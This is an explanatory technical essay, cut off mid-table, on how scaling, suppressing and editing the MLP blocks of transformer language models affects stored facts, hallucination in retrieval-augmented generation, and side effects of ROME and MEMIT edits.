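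A rescaled model stays equivalent to the original only until it is trained further. Kim trained a model with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps and then rescaled all its matrix pairs, by a larger factor in each successive layer. The loss on held-out text changed by less than 0.0001. But after another 5,000 steps, the rescaled model had a perplexity of 24.6, against 20.8 for a copy that had not been rescaled. Standard training methods update both copies by about the same amount, which is too little for an enlarged matrix and too much for its shrunken partner. Equalising the sizes within each pair when training resumed, and every 50 steps after that, brought perplexity to within 0.02 of the unscaled copy's. The choice of which matrix to scale is therefore likely to affect later fine-tuning, even if both choices give the same model at first.

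### The scale that training settles on

Training determines the normal size of a block's output. Noise in the updates makes the weights grow, while weight decay counteracts this growth by shrinking them slightly at every step. The typical size of a weight matrix settles at a value proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay.

Velikanov and colleagues used this relation in January 2026 to force MLP blocks away from their usual scale. They trained models with half a billion parameters that combine attention and MLP blocks with state-space blocks, which also carry information between positions. They varied η and λ for the three MLP matrices but kept the product ηλ constant, which changed the matrices' size but not their relative learning speed. They also froze the learned multipliers in the normalisation steps to make it harder for the model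 to compensate.

Models with larger MLP matrices than usual ended training with a worse loss. The damage disappeared when the researchers gave each MLP matrix a single learnable multiplier. These multipliers shrank as the matrices grew, and the outputs of all the blocks stayed at a constant size. Without the multipliers, the other blocks adjusted as the MLP outputs grew. The state-space outputs grew at the same rate, and the attention outputs grew more slowly. The results were nearly the same with the Adam and Muon optimizers.

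This suggests that a model performs best with a certain balance between its blocks, and that training moves it back towards that balance. The experiment was meant to stop the attention and state-space blocks from adapting, but they adapted anyway, which makes the result harder to interpret. The loss may be worse partly because some mismatch remained and partly because growing made the other blocks less effective.

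Ordinary training doesn't reach the best possible balance, either. When Velikanov and colleagues added learnable multipliers to every matrix, the outputs of later layers tended to grow. In a longer run with a separate multiplier for each row and column, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 32.0% with Adam and from 31.9% to 33.0% with Muon. The gains were generally larger on reasoning tests than on knowledge tests.

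In these experiments, the rest of the network could adapt to the MLP's new scale over billions of tokens of training. When someone multiplies a block in a finished model by 1.5, all the other weights stay the same, so later blocks can't adapt to the change. The training result makes it plausible that the relative scale of MLP blocks matters, but it doesn't measure how much performance a finished model loses at a given α.

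If the loss is lowest at α = 1 after training, the loss curve is flat there, and for small changes the loss should rise roughly with the square of the distance from 1. Moving α to 0.8 would then raise the loss about four times as much as moving it to 0.9. If weight decay has instead left the block's output slightly too small or too large, the curve still slopes at α = 1, and a small step in the right direction would reduce the loss.

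## What happened when researchers scaled whole MLP blocks?

Most experiments that scale whole MLP blocks come from work on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and puts them into the model's prompt. The model should answer from these documents, but it sometimes gives a remembered answer that contradicts them. If MLP blocks supply the remembered answers, amplifying the blocks should make such contradictions more common, and suppressing the blocks should make them rarer.

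### Five blocks at ten times their normal output

Sun and colleagues first looked for the MLP blocks most closely linked to hallucination in Llama-2-7B-chat. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked those that contradict their source document or go beyond it. For each token of a response, they converted the residual stream into word probabilities just before and just after every MLP block (a method known as the logit lens) and measured the difference between the two sets. In the later layers, this "parametric knowledge score" was higher for hallucinated responses than for truthful ones. They named the later blocks whose scores correlated most strongly with hallucination "Knowledge FFNs".

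They then multiplied the outputs of the top five MLP blocks by ten and measured the loss on truthful responses, which rises as the model assigns those responses lower probability. As a control, they did the same to the nearest blocks in adjacent layers. Amplifying the top five raised the loss significantly more.

A factor of ten is very far from normal operation. In the earlier worked example, it cuts the share of everything else in the normalised stream from 0.80 to 0.13, and Sun and colleagues amplified five blocks at once. Such a model may be bad at producing any sensible text, which would raise the loss on truthful responses regardless of what the blocks store. The control helps only partly, because it matches blocks by position, not output size, and a block with a larger normal output will do more damage when that output is multiplied by ten. The experiment also didn't check whether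 the amplified model gave remembered answers.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) nevertheless calls this account "causally validated". The experiment shows that, at an extreme setting, the five blocks affect truthful responses more than neighbouring blocks do, but it doesn't show that they overwrite the document with stored facts.

The score is also flawed because it registers any change a block makes to the predicted words, whether or not the change comes from a stored fact. *FACTUM* (2026) calls the logit lens an unreliable proxy and measures the length of the block's output vector instead. It also suggests that MLP activity while a model writes a citation could be a kind of internal fact-checking, in which case a strong output might accompany a correct citation.

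Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, zeroed the activations of eight randomly chosen MLP blocks and found that hallucination scores fell. But a zeroed block leaves the residual stream unchanged, so its part of the score automatically drops to zero. Wang measured only the scores, not whether the answers improved.

Sun and colleagues also built a method for reducing hallucinations, called AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"). When the model seems about to hallucinate, AARF scales down the Knowledge FFNs and scales up the copying heads, which are attention heads that carry tokens over from earlier text. It scaled the FFNs by 0.2 and the heads by 5 on RAGTruth, and by 0.5 and 2 on a second dataset, Dolly. GPT-4o compared the responses with those of the unmodified models and judged that AARF reduced hallucinations to some extent. Because AARF makes both changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much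 the MLP suppression contributed.

The number of blocks AARF suppresses is also unclear. For Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth, the token-level hallucination score uses 30 of the model's 32 MLP blocks, and AARF's formula refers to the same set. Multiplying the outputs of 30 blocks by 0.2 would remove most of what the MLP blocks contribute, and the model probably couldn't still write well. Sun and colleagues don't list AARF's blocks separately, so it may suppress fewer.

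### Choosing eight blocks by their activity

Huang and colleagues chose their blocks differently. They asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct each question five times without a document and kept the questions it answered the same way at least three times. Two other language models then compared the remembered answer with a document containing the correct one. If both flagged a conflict, the question went into a conflict set, where the model's remembered answer is wrong. Otherwise it went into an agreement set.

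The researchers measured the share of neurons in each MLP block that had a positive activation, averaged over the tokens of the answer. They subtracted the agreement set's average from the conflict set's and selected the eight of 32 blocks with the largest difference. The most affected blocks typically lie between 60% and 85% of the way up the network. The pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5-32B and LLaMA-3-70B.

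This measure counts active neurons but ignores what they add to the output. In LLaMA 3's gated blocks, a neuron with a negative coefficient also changes the output, so a block with fewer positive activations isn't necessarily contributing less. The selected blocks are also above the site where causal tracing found factual recall, which is about a third of the way up the model. They may therefore help turn a recalled fact into an answer without being where the model looks it up.

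### Small changes in both directions

Huang and colleagues multiplied the activations of the eight blocks by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and measured the loss on both sets of questions. In the conflict set, the loss on the remembered answers rose steadily as the factor fell. At 1.25, the loss fell below its normal level, so the model became more likely to give a remembered answer that the document contradicts.

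This is better evidence than the tenfold test because modest amplification made the remembered answers more probable, whereas general damage would have made them less probable. The direction is the same as in the Portland example, where amplifying the MLP block favours Seattle.

The moderate rise in loss on the agreement set at 1.25 is harder to explain. In these questions memory and document give the same answer, so if the blocks simply added stored knowledge, amplifying them should have made that answer more probable. The blocks were selected for being most active on questions where the model's memory is wrong, so they may contribute something specific to those questions, such as a guess at a common answer. Even a 25% increase may also disturb the later layers enough to outweigh any gain in recall.

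The appendix contradicts itself about how suppression affects the agreement set. One paragraph reports that the loss fell as the factor decreased, and suggests that suppression may even improve faithful answers. Another reports that the loss rose mildly. Both accounts are consistent with the rise in loss at a factor of 1.25. In the first, the loss increases with the factor from 0 to 1.25. In the second, it is lowest near 1 and rises on both sides, as one would expect if training had settled on the best scale for these blocks. Suppression would be harmless on these questions under the first account but not the second.

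Huang and colleagues also examined the answers the model wrote. Lowering the factor reduced its use of remembered answers on two benchmarks, without further training.

### How much suppression adds to training

The finished system suppresses the eight blocks completely and adds a small module trained on 32,580 questions with documents. Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the conflict questions. Context recall measures how well the responses agree with the document, and memory recall how well they agree with the remembered answer:

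| Version of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Context recall | Memory recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Training only | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Suppression only | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| Training, selected blocks suppressed | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Training, eight middle blocks suppressed | 67.11 | 6.85 |
| Training, eight random blocks suppressed | 67.65 | 7.20 |
| Training, eight bottom blocks suppressed | 62.29 | 7.15 |

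After training, suppressing the selected blocks lowered memory recall only from 7.01 to 6.18 and left context recall almost unchanged. Without training, suppression lowered memory recall from 10.89 to 6.32. Either method alone therefore achieves most of the reduction in memory recall, and combining them adds little.

The bottom row shows that suppressing the bottom eight blocks lowered the trained model's context recall by about seven points without reducing its use of remembered answers. This is evidence against the idea that MLP blocks only store facts, since these blocks seem to help the model process the prompt. Huang and colleagues also suppressed between 1 and 15 blocks, in order of their activation difference. Memory recall kept falling as they added blocks, but context recall dropped sharply once they reached ten. They suggest that suppressing this many blocks interferes with functions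 other than knowledge storage.

Huang and colleagues also compared MLP blocks with other targets in the same eight layers. Suppressing attention instead gave a memory recall of 6.81. Suppressing both gave the lowest memory recall, 6.03, but context recall fell to 62.52. The difference between MLP blocks and attention is well under one point, and they report no margins of error.

The model could still recall facts with the eight blocks switched off. Huang and colleagues examined 50 of the finished system's wrong answers and found that in 11 it had reverted to a remembered answer, often a date, a count or a name. They then asked the model each of those 11 questions five times, and for eight of them it gave the same wrong answer every time. Some other part of the model must supply these answers.

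As in the Portland example, a model that relies on the document answers wrongly when the document is false. ConFiQA is a benchmark whose documents are deliberately false. On its single-fact questions, the unmodified model gave the document's answer 26.2% of the time, an ordinarily fine-tuned model 78.0%, and the finished system 81.2%. Most of that increase again comes from training, and all of it consists of false answers.

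### Arithmetic suffers most

Huang and colleagues looked for side effects by running the finished system on three other benchmarks, changing only the factor on the eight blocks. GSM8K contains school maths problems that the model solves in writing, GPQA contains difficult science questions with four answer options, and CoQA contains questions that form a conversation.

| Factor | GSM8K | GPQA | CoQA |
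|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 30.6% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 54.4% | 28.8% | 52.3% |
| 0 | 9.9% | 27.9% | 45.6% |

Huang and colleagues interpret the lower average score as a sign that their method effectively suppresses parametric knowledge. But nearly four-fifths of the drop comes from GSM8K, which requires few facts about the world. If the blocks only stored facts, suppressing them should have hurt the science questions most.

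The small change on GPQA doesn't show that the model's scientific knowledge survived, because the model scored only slightly above guessing to begin with. Its scores correspond to 137 right answers out of 448 at full strength and 125 with the blocks off, while guessing would give about 112 (25%). The model lost about half of its advantage over guessing, but a difference of 12 questions could easily be chance.

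GSM8K may also exaggerate the damage, because one wrong step can ruin a solution. Suppose a problem takes eight steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 66% of such problems, but only 10% if suppression lowers its success rate per step to 75%. A moderate loss of reliability at each step would be enough to produce a fall like the one in the table.

Still, arithmetic itself seems vulnerable. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer near the middle of Llama and Qwen models substantially lowered accuracy on 200 arithmetic problems that needed no written solution. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) compares maths with factual recall in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Removing the most critical layers cut maths scores by 60–80%, while the largest drops on TriviaQA were 10–30%.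 Both studies removed attention along with the MLP block, so they can't show which of the two the arithmetic depended on.

Huang and colleagues' training method further complicates the GSM8K result. They trained the module with the eight blocks switched off (a factor of 0), so it was not trained at a factor of 1. Part of the training also pushed the model to give the right answer a much higher probability with a document than without one. A model can achieve this by getting worse at answering without a document, and GSM8K and GPQA provide none. Some of the collapse at factor 0 may therefore come from the training. At factor 1, the system scored about as well on GSM8K as an ordinarily fine-tuned model (63.7% against 64.1%), so the training did no lasting harm to its arithmetic with the blocks restored. There is no GSM8K score for the original model with the same eight blocks suppressed to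 compare against.

Still, the eight blocks in LLaMA are very different from the fact stores that Dugan and colleagues built, which could be swapped with barely any effect on the words around the facts. The LLaMA blocks clearly do more than store facts.

### Removing one block at a time

Some MLP blocks even seem to make a model less accurate. *PragWorld* (2025) tests how well models keep track of short conversations after small changes in wording. In Phi-3.5-mini, removing the MLP block in layer 2, 9 or 16 lowered accuracy, but removing the block in any one of seven other layers raised it. The study attributes the gains to misleading shortcuts in those blocks. With so many layers to try, some of the gains may be noise, but they show that removing a block doesn't necessarily make a model worse at a particular task.

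There is also some evidence against a special role for MLP blocks in recall. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that progressively removed attention from the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in one version along with their MLP blocks and in another with those blocks left in place. Scores on knowledge tasks and on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, followed similar trends in both versions. The study concludes that retrieval doesn't rely heavily on the MLP blocks in those layers. But the experiment never removed an MLP block while leaving attention intact. If an MLP block needs input from the attention in its own layer, keeping the block without that attention would help little, even if it stores many facts.

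### Turning every block down

Jaiswal and colleagues came closest to a uniform test by lowering α for all of a model's MLP blocks at once. They had trained this model, which has about a billion parameters, with an unusual design in which the MLP blocks receive only the current token's starting vector, not the residual stream. Scaling one MLP block therefore can't change the input to another, though it can still affect attention in later layers.

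| α | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24.3 | 36.1% | 51.6% | 37.2% | 70.2% |
| 0.8 | 25.5 | 35.5% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 53.7 | 10.9% | 31.7% | 33.0% | 68.0% |

Jaiswal and colleagues classify the first three columns as recall and the last two as reasoning, and conclude that recall depends more on the MLP blocks. The drop on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, supports this. At α = 0.8, the ARC-Easy score fell by 7.5 points, while the score on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, did not fall.

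The classification is debatable, though, because LAMBADA is at least partly a test of using the prompt. The model must predict the last word of a passage, and the task is designed so that readers need the whole passage to guess it. Scores on two other reasoning tasks, WinoGrande and BoolQ, also barely changed, but they had little room to fall. The model started at 52.3% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, and at 62.1% on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" gives about 62%.

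The perplexity figures fit the idea that the loss is lowest at α = 1 and rises with the square of the distance from it, but only for small changes in α. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity. Moving α to 0.8 raised the loss 3.8 times as much as moving it to 0.9, close to the predicted factor of four. Moving it to 0.5 raised the loss 64 times as much, when the predicted factor was 25. Small reductions in α therefore do little damage, but the damage grows quickly as α falls further.

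A conventional model that Jaiswal and colleagues trained for comparison degraded more under the same reductions. When they removed its MLP blocks one at a time, removing those near the two ends of the network did the most damage. Both results suggest that the table understates how much uniform suppression would harm an ordinary transformer. None of these runs used a scaling factor above 1.

### The missing test of amplification

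No published experiment appears to amplify MLP blocks uniformly and measure the effect on a broad set of stored facts. The claim that amplification strengthens all of a model's knowledge at once therefore rests on the algebra and on partial tests. The algebra covers only the block's own output, and in Huang and colleagues' sweep, a correct remembered answer became less likely on the agreement questions.

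Newer work uses finer control. *SPARK* (2026) criticises methods that suppress a fixed subset of MLP blocks whatever the context. It assumes that any MLP block may carry parametric knowledge, and adjusts how much each one contributes as the model generates text. The method covers the whole network, but because the adjustment varies, its results don't show the effect of scaling every block by a single constant.

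Scaling MLP blocks by the same constant may also have very different effects on different prompts. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) removed groups of five MLP blocks at the tokens for a person, building or artwork in models that process both text and images. When the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, the removal shifted the model towards the prompt's answer if the subject appeared as a picture, but much less if it appeared as a name. With a name, attention to the contradicting statement had apparently already weakened the recall, so scaling the blocks would change less.

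A direct test would take several thousand facts that a model states correctly without a document and scale all the model's MLP blocks by factors such as 1.05, 1.1 and 1.25. It would need to count right answers, wrong answers of the right type, and incoherent text separately, because the same factor can improve recall and cause general damage. Repeating the test with attention amplified by the same factors would show whether any effect was specific to MLP blocks.

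## How does a targeted edit change one fact, and what else does it change?

Scaling a block changes its output for every input, while a targeted edit is meant to change the output for only one subject. ROME is the easiest method to follow because it changes one matrix in one step, and its formula gives the share of the change that also applies to any other subject.

### The steps of ROME

To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor first has to choose a block and a token position. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose a middle layer and the subject's last token, then checked that choice by trying ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits at the subject's last token carried over best to reworded prompts, with a peak at layer 18 of 48.

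The next step is to compute the edit key k*, which is the block's hidden activations at "Needle" averaged over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens. The model generates these openings itself.

The program then looks for a target output v*. It treats the block's output at "Needle" as a free vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, without touching any weights. The quantity to minimise has two parts:

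−log P("Paris" after "The Space Needle is in") + drift in the predictions after "Space Needle is a"

The first part shrinks as the model assigns Paris a higher probability. The drift term (a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another) is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower while its location changes.

Finally, the program changes the block's output matrix W so that it returns v* when it receives k*:

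W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the desired output minus the block's current output. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines which inputs receive that difference. Multiplying W_new by k* cancels the fraction and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is exactly the desired output v*.

Many other changes to W would also produce the target output. ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for existing keys least, measured by total squared error. Meng and colleagues estimated how those keys are distributed using activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. C is the sum of kkᵀ over these activations, so it reflects how often and how strongly they point in each direction. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ shrinks its components in common directions, which shifts the change to W towards rare ones.

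To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. Each statement comes with reworded prompts and with prompts about "neighbours", which are other subjects for which the old answer is true and should not change. For the Space Needle, these would be other things in Seattle. Each score is the share of prompts for which the desired answer is more probable than the alternative.

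| Edit | New answer ahead | New answer ahead, reworded prompt | Right answer ahead, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time | 22.2% → 100.0% | 24.7% → 96.4% | 78.1% → 75.4% |
| ROME, GPT-J, one fact at a time | 16.3% → 99.9% | 18.6% → 99.1% | 83.0% → 78.9% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J, 10,000 facts at once | 15.2% → 98.9% | 17.7% → 88.6% | 83.5% → 73.7% |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX, 10,000 facts at once | 16.8% → 97.2% | 18.3% → 82.2% | 81.6% → 70.8% |

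None of the other methods that Meng and colleagues tested did well on all three scores. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer of GPT-2 XL also inserted every new answer, but it cut the neighbours' score from 78.1% to 40.4%. A constrained version, which limits how far each weight can move, kept that score at 70.3% but succeeded on only 48.7% of reworded prompts.

An edit works in one direction only. The key k* appears when the text contains the words "Space Needle", so a prompt like "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" produces a different key. Meng and colleagues note that changing the fact in both directions takes two edits.

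### Many facts, several layers

The MEMIT rows in the table come from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT inserts a whole batch of facts into a matrix with one change:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K₁ is the edit key for one new fact, and the matching column of R is the change in output required for that fact. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves existing content better but makes new facts harder to insert. ROME's formula matches one target exactly, while MEMIT's minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts together.

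MEMIT also divides each edit among several blocks, in the hope that six small changes will do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing pointed to. For each fact, the program finds a vector for the residual stream at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every layer supplied its share exactly, all six would contribute equally. The program recomputes the activations after each layer, because a change to one block alters the input to the next.

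When Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert the same 10,000 facts into GPT-J one after another, all three scores ended up at about 50%, which is chance level. MEMIT's scores were therefore a large advance in 2022, but the share of neighbours for which the right answer was ahead still fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method they tested had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays.

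### How much of an edit reaches other subjects

To find out what a ROME edit does to some other key k, multiply the change in W by k:

change in output for k = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For every other subject, the edit adds the same vector, v* − Wk*, to the layer's output, multiplied by a number that depends on how similar that subject's key is to k*. If C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, that number is their cosine similarity. A subject whose key has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with k* therefore receives 30% of the change.

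Suppose Seattle's logit leads Paris's by 4 for both the Space Needle and Pike Place Market, a food market in Seattle. The edit shifts the Space Needle's logits by 8 in favour of Paris, so Paris now leads by 4. If the market's key has a cosine of 0.3 with k*, and the later layers pass the change on in proportion, Seattle's lead there shrinks by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Seattle still leads by 1.6, but its odds relative to Paris have dropped from about 55 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

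CounterFact's neighbour score would not detect this, because the right answer is still more probable than the inserted one. Meng and colleagues also measured the gap between the two probabilities. For neighbours in GPT-J, the average gap fell from 7.3 to 5.2 percentage points, while the share where the right answer was more probable fell by much less in relative terms, from 83.0% to 78.9%.

In a real block C isn't the identity. Take a block with two hidden neurons, where the first one's squared activation is on average four times the second's and the two vary independently. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With k* = (0.6, 0.8), the shares are:

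| Other key | Share of the change, C ignored | Share of the change, C used |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a common direction | 60% | 21% |
| (0, 1), a rare direction | 80% | 110% |

Using C reduces the total disturbance in ordinary text by shifting the unintended change to keys that rarely occur. A subject whose key lies in a rare direction can even receive more of the change than the edited subject. This is a weakness if the text sample used to estimate C contains little of what users later ask about.

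Multiplying the matrix by α has a different effect:

change in output for k = (α − 1)Wk

At α = 1.1, scaling gives every subject 10% more of what the block already contributed, regardless of how similar the keys are. It therefore strengthens "Seattle" for Pike Place Market if the block was already contributing it. The Space Needle edit instead adds some "Paris" to the market's output, which wasn't there before. The edit doesn't affect subjects whose keys have no overlap with k*, and it pushes the output away from "Paris" for subjects whose keys have negative overlap. Scaling changes more subjects, but an edit that leaks to other subjects can introduce errors that scaling one matrix wouldn't.

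### Other facts about the same subject

Overlap is largest between prompts about the same subject. The activations at "Reus" can't depend on later tokens, so they are identical in "Marco Reus is a citizen of" and "Marco Reus is married to". An edit to the footballer's citizenship therefore changes the activations at "Reus" by the same amount in both prompts. The model keeps its answer about his marriage only if v* still encodes it, or if later layers pick out the right information despite the change. The drift term protects only the prompt "Marco Reus is a".

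In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage by adding questions about other facts on the edited subject to CounterFact. They kept the questions that the original model answered correctly and checked whether, after the edit, the right answer still had a higher probability than the inserted one. It did in only 53.6% of cases after a ROME edit to Llama 2. The score for neighbouring subjects fell much less, from 81.2% to 77.4%. The same-subject score was even lower in GPT-J (48.5%) and GPT-2 XL (41.1%). A model edited to make Reus British may thus give "Britain" a higher probability than the right answer to a question unrelated to citizenship.

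Text samples in the ROME paper show the same problem. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed much the same. The vaccine claim could be a sensible consequence of the new field, since someone who believed that Curie was a doctor might guess something similar. That explanation doesn't apply to the questions Liu and colleagues used, which were about unrelated facts.

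Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by editing in a later layer, at the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "is a citizen of". The activations there depend on both the subject and the question. In GPT-2 XL, the same-subject score rose from 41.1% to 78.5%, but success on reworded prompts dropped from 96.4% to 71.5%, and the score for neighbours from 76.0% to 68.6%. Without an extra term in the formula to protect other subjects, the neighbours' score would have been 35.1%. This trade-off follows from the algebra. At "of", the key for Marco Reus resembles the keys for other people's citizenship, so moving the edit there makes it affect his other facts less and other people more.

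A second edit to the same subject can also undo the first. With ROME, the second edit sets the block's output for k* to a new target, and the search for that target does nothing to preserve the earlier edit. With MEMIT, two facts about one subject in the same batch can weaken each other. Let s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*, which is large when the formula can change the output for k* with little effect on the outputs for other keys. A single fact then gets s/(1 + s) of the change it needs, while each of two facts with the same key gets s/(1 + 2s). For s = 9, the share drops from 90% to 47%.

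Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, looked for this effect in GPT-J. They kept the total number of MEMIT edits fixed and made one, two or three edits per subject. Edits succeeded less often when each subject had more of them, but the effect on neighbouring subjects and perplexity stayed the same.

In a follow-up, they applied a series of edits to several models and then tested the first edit. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject. They also made pairs of edits and compared their keys. The keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit in such a pair succeeded much less often.

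ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET all showed this weakness, while three other methods hardly did. Duan and colleagues point out that those three were less effective to begin with, so their effectiveness had less room to fall.

### Other subjects, and other names for the same one

Two subjects can have similar keys because they appear in similar contexts. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) took subjects from CounterFact and searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the closest unrelated keys in Llama 2. They measured closeness with k*ᵀC⁻¹k, the numerator of the leak fraction. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that breaks off at "Kobe", and the closest for the BMW Z3 was a passage that ends in "The Toyota Celica".

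These pairs are worst cases because they are the closest matches in a huge search. Yan and colleagues also didn't divide the scores (3,899 for the Jordan pair) by the score of k* with itself, so the scores are not shares of the change. The pairs do support the idea that an edit leaks mainly to related entities. They may also help explain why sports were hard to edit with MEMIT, since many athletes probably have overlapping keys.

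The opposite problem is that the same subject can have different keys. Yan and colleagues compared a subject's usual key with its key under another name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", on a similarity scale where the original key scores 1. Keys for other names generally scored below 0.4, and some were no more similar to the original than a random key. When 512 tokens of unrelated text came before the subject, scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

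Low similarity matters because an edit adds a new term to W without erasing the old association, and the new term outweighs the old association only when the key is close enough to k*. If Slovenia's second name has a similarity of 0.4, the output is the old one plus 40% of the change. In the Space Needle example, 40% of a shift of 8 is 3.2, so Seattle would still lead by 0.8.

The reworded prompts in CounterFact don't test for this, since they always keep the subject's exact name. Yan and colleagues tested it on 400 facts in Llama 2:

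| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| 512 tokens of unrelated text in front | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Another name for the subject | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| The name's tokens in random order | 13.0% | 30.0% |

The bottom row is harder to count as a failure, because a scrambled name arguably isn't the subject's name any more. The 61% for other names is surprisingly high for keys that mostly score below 0.4. The likely reason is that edits overshoot. In GPT-2 XL, ROME left the new answer an average of 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one, so a fraction of that shift can often be enough to change the answer.

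But overshooting also makes the leak more harmful. If the edit shifts the Space Needle's logits by 12 instead of 8, any key with an overlap of more than a third will switch to Paris, including those of other subjects. Making an edit stronger therefore helps it hold under more of the subject's names but also changes more of its neighbours. Yan and colleagues get around this trade-off with an extra trained module that moves the keys of a subject's other names towards k*. It raised ROME's success on names absent from the module's training data from 62.6% to 75.5%, and lowered locality from 96.1% to 94.6%.

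### Old answers that come back

If the old association is still in the model, the right prompt might bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit "superficial" when the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when a suitable prefix is added. For example, after an edit changed Llama 3 8B's answer for the U.S. president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the prefix "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" led the model to name Biden again.

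They tried three kinds of prefix. The figures are the share of prompts on which the edited Llama 3 gave the old answer:

| Prefix | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old answer | 55% | 53% |
| The old answer, repeated | 62% | 40% |
| A question that names the subject and the old answer | 38% | 37% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which the old answer had already come back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or a third method. But the table shows that an edit can score perfectly on the plain prompt and still fail this way.

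To find the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the prefix and copied residual-stream vectors from one run to the other. Copying early-layer vectors at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. Copying at that position still left the old answer ranked below the new one, so the prefix seems to weaken the edit there without restoring the old fact. A changed context shifts the subject's key, as Yan and colleagues found with long texts, and a shifted key would weaken the edit in this way.

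The old answer became more likely than the new one at the end of the prompt, in the later layers. Using the logit lens, Xie and colleagues found that the MLP blocks there lowered the old answer's probability, while some attention blocks raised it sharply. When they switched off the attention heads that promoted it most, its average probability in Llama 3 edited with ROME fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely on average, so these heads are only part of the cause.

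Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads' output matrices encode the original knowledge. Their main evidence is that, in many cases, the old answer can be decoded from a few directions in these matrices. But all three prefixes contain the old answer, so a head that only copies words from the prompt would give the same result. Testing a prefix that repeats a third, wrong answer would help distinguish the two explanations. If the heads store the fact, editing MLP blocks can never fully replace it, whereas if they only copy, the error comes from the prompt and might also occur in an unedited model.

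### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME and MEMIT both use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, which assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

They traced each fact separately and found that the peak was often outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model. For many facts it was in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 99%.

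If the assumption were right, an edit at a given layer should work best on the facts with a strong tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in the edit scores each factor could explain:

| Factors used to predict the score | Variance explained |
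|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing result adds 0.1 percentage points.

One objection is that there was very little left to predict. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the drop at that layer, and when nearly all edits succeed, no measurement could do much to predict the differences between them. Hase and colleagues partly answered this objection by repeating the analysis with scores for reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second dataset. They reached the same conclusion each time.

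They also changed the task, in case inserting a falsehood was the wrong test for a method that finds true facts:

| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
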